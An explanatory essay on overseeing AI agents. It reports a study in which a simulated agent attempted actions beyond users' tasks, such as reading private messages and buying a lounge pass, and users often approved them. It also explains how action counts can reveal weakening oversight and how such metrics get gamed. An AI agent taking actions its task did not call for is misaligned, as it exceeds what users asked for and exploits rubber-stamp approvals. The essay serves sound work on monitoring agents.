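An approval in a log shows that someone agreed to an action, but not that the user's task called for it. Yan tested this difference with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent tried to take 18 actions. The tasks needed eleven of them, while the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks.

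One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest, including all seven extra ones, to the participant. A third group set rules in advance and decided only on the actions they had set to "ask".

| Group | Requests to approve an extra action | Approved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 238 | 96 | 40.3% |
| Asked when the model was unsure | 308 | 142 | 46.1% |
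| Asked when their own rules required it | 199 | 133 | 66.8% |

In the group with standing rules, 148 extra actions went through. Participants approved 133 by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically because participants had chosen "allow". Of the 35 people in this group, 33 approved at least one extra action. Yan also matched 56 of the requests to answers from before the simulation in which the participant had said the agent should never take that action. Participants approved 24 of those 56.

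Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Among participants who had to decide on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would find helpful. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People can extend a task by agreeing to something new, so going beyond the original request isn't always harmful. But if a company automatically counts approved actions as correct, it will underestimate its error rate.

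If the company's agents attempted 1,000 actions that their tasks didn't call for, and people approved 40.3% of them, the checks would stop 597 and let 403 through, each with a valid approval in the log. To find the 403, an auditor would have to compare the actions with the customers' original instructions, so the log should include those instructions as well as the approvals.

These percentages may not apply to real work, because the study took about 11 minutes on average and participants risked no money or private data of their own. The difference between the groups is also hard to explain, because participants with standing rules saw only requests they had chosen to see, and Yan later recruited more people for that group alone. The study still provides good evidence that people often approve actions they never asked for. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control,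 so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor substitute for checking what they approved.

### What counts can show that tests before release can't

Despite these gaps, counts can reveal changes that no test before release could. A test can measure what an agent can do, but not how many companies will use it, what they will connect it to or how closely they will watch it. Anthropic argues that how independently agents act in practice depends on the model, the user and the product. When it published its study in February 2026, the best-known test of long tasks estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. The two figures measure different things, but people were clearly giving the agent much less freedom than it had in the test.

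The most direct use of counts is to track growth in exposure. Anthropic reported that the share of projects on GitHub with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. A company can learn from growth even if it doesn't know its error rate. If its payments rise from 100 to 300 a month, the error rate has to fall by two-thirds to keep the expected number of wrong payments the same. The directors can then ask what has improved enough to make that likely.

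Counts can also show **concentration**, such as how much of the company's money moves in one payment or how many of its irreversible actions depend on one model. If a single model makes 95% of the deletions, an error in its next update could affect nearly all of them. The company can prepare for this without knowing how likely an error is, for example by trying the update on a few customers first.

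**Weakening oversight** may appear in the log before it causes harm, for example as faster approvals or a fall in the share of actions that anyone approves. But the study of Claude Code found that experienced users who approve fewer actions may interrupt the agent more often, so the company should also count interruptions.

**Breaches of a set limit** need the least interpretation. In June, two payments above $1,000 went through without approval. The company knows that its control failed both times, even if both suppliers received the right amount, and it can justify fixing the rule without estimating losses.

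### When a count becomes a target

A count is less informative once people have a reason to change it. Suppose the directors promise managers a bonus if irreversible actions fall below 0.5% of calls. The managers could improve the agents' work, but they could also have them make 1,000,000 unnecessary reads. That would cut the share from 0.8% to 0.4%, even though the agents sent, deleted and paid as much as before.

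A target for reducing the number of payments could increase risk. If the agents combined 100 payments into ten batches, the count would fall by 90%, but one mistake could misdirect ten suppliers' money. A target for the share of actions with human approval would reward people for clicking "approve" faster. The easiest way for the company to meet a target for fewer confirmed errors would be to stop checking for errors.

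Legal risk can have the same effect as a bonus. Trout and colleagues warn that companies may bury an investigation's findings because someone could use them as evidence of negligence. A company that investigates thoroughly may report more errors than one that investigates little, and so look less safe.

Self-driving cars provide a useful comparison. California required companies that tested them on public roads to report "disengagements", occasions when the automated system stopped driving and a person took over. Lin and colleagues explain that the state never meant these reports to be used to rank companies, which tested different cars on different roads. If investors ranked them anyway, a company could improve its figure by choosing easier roads. It could also discourage its safety drivers from taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

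The directors can make such tricks harder by pairing each count with another figure that would reveal them. Adding unnecessary reads doesn't change the number of irreversible actions per customer task. Combining 100 payments into ten batches doesn't change the total amount paid, but makes the average transfer ten times as large. The directors can also have the auditor choose which calls to check for errors, so that managers can't lower the error rate by checking less.

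Some targets, such as no payments above $1,000 without approval, are reasonable because they directly describe what the company wants. But an employee under pressure to meet this target could split a $4,750 payment into five, so the company should also count payments just below the limit and total them by payee.
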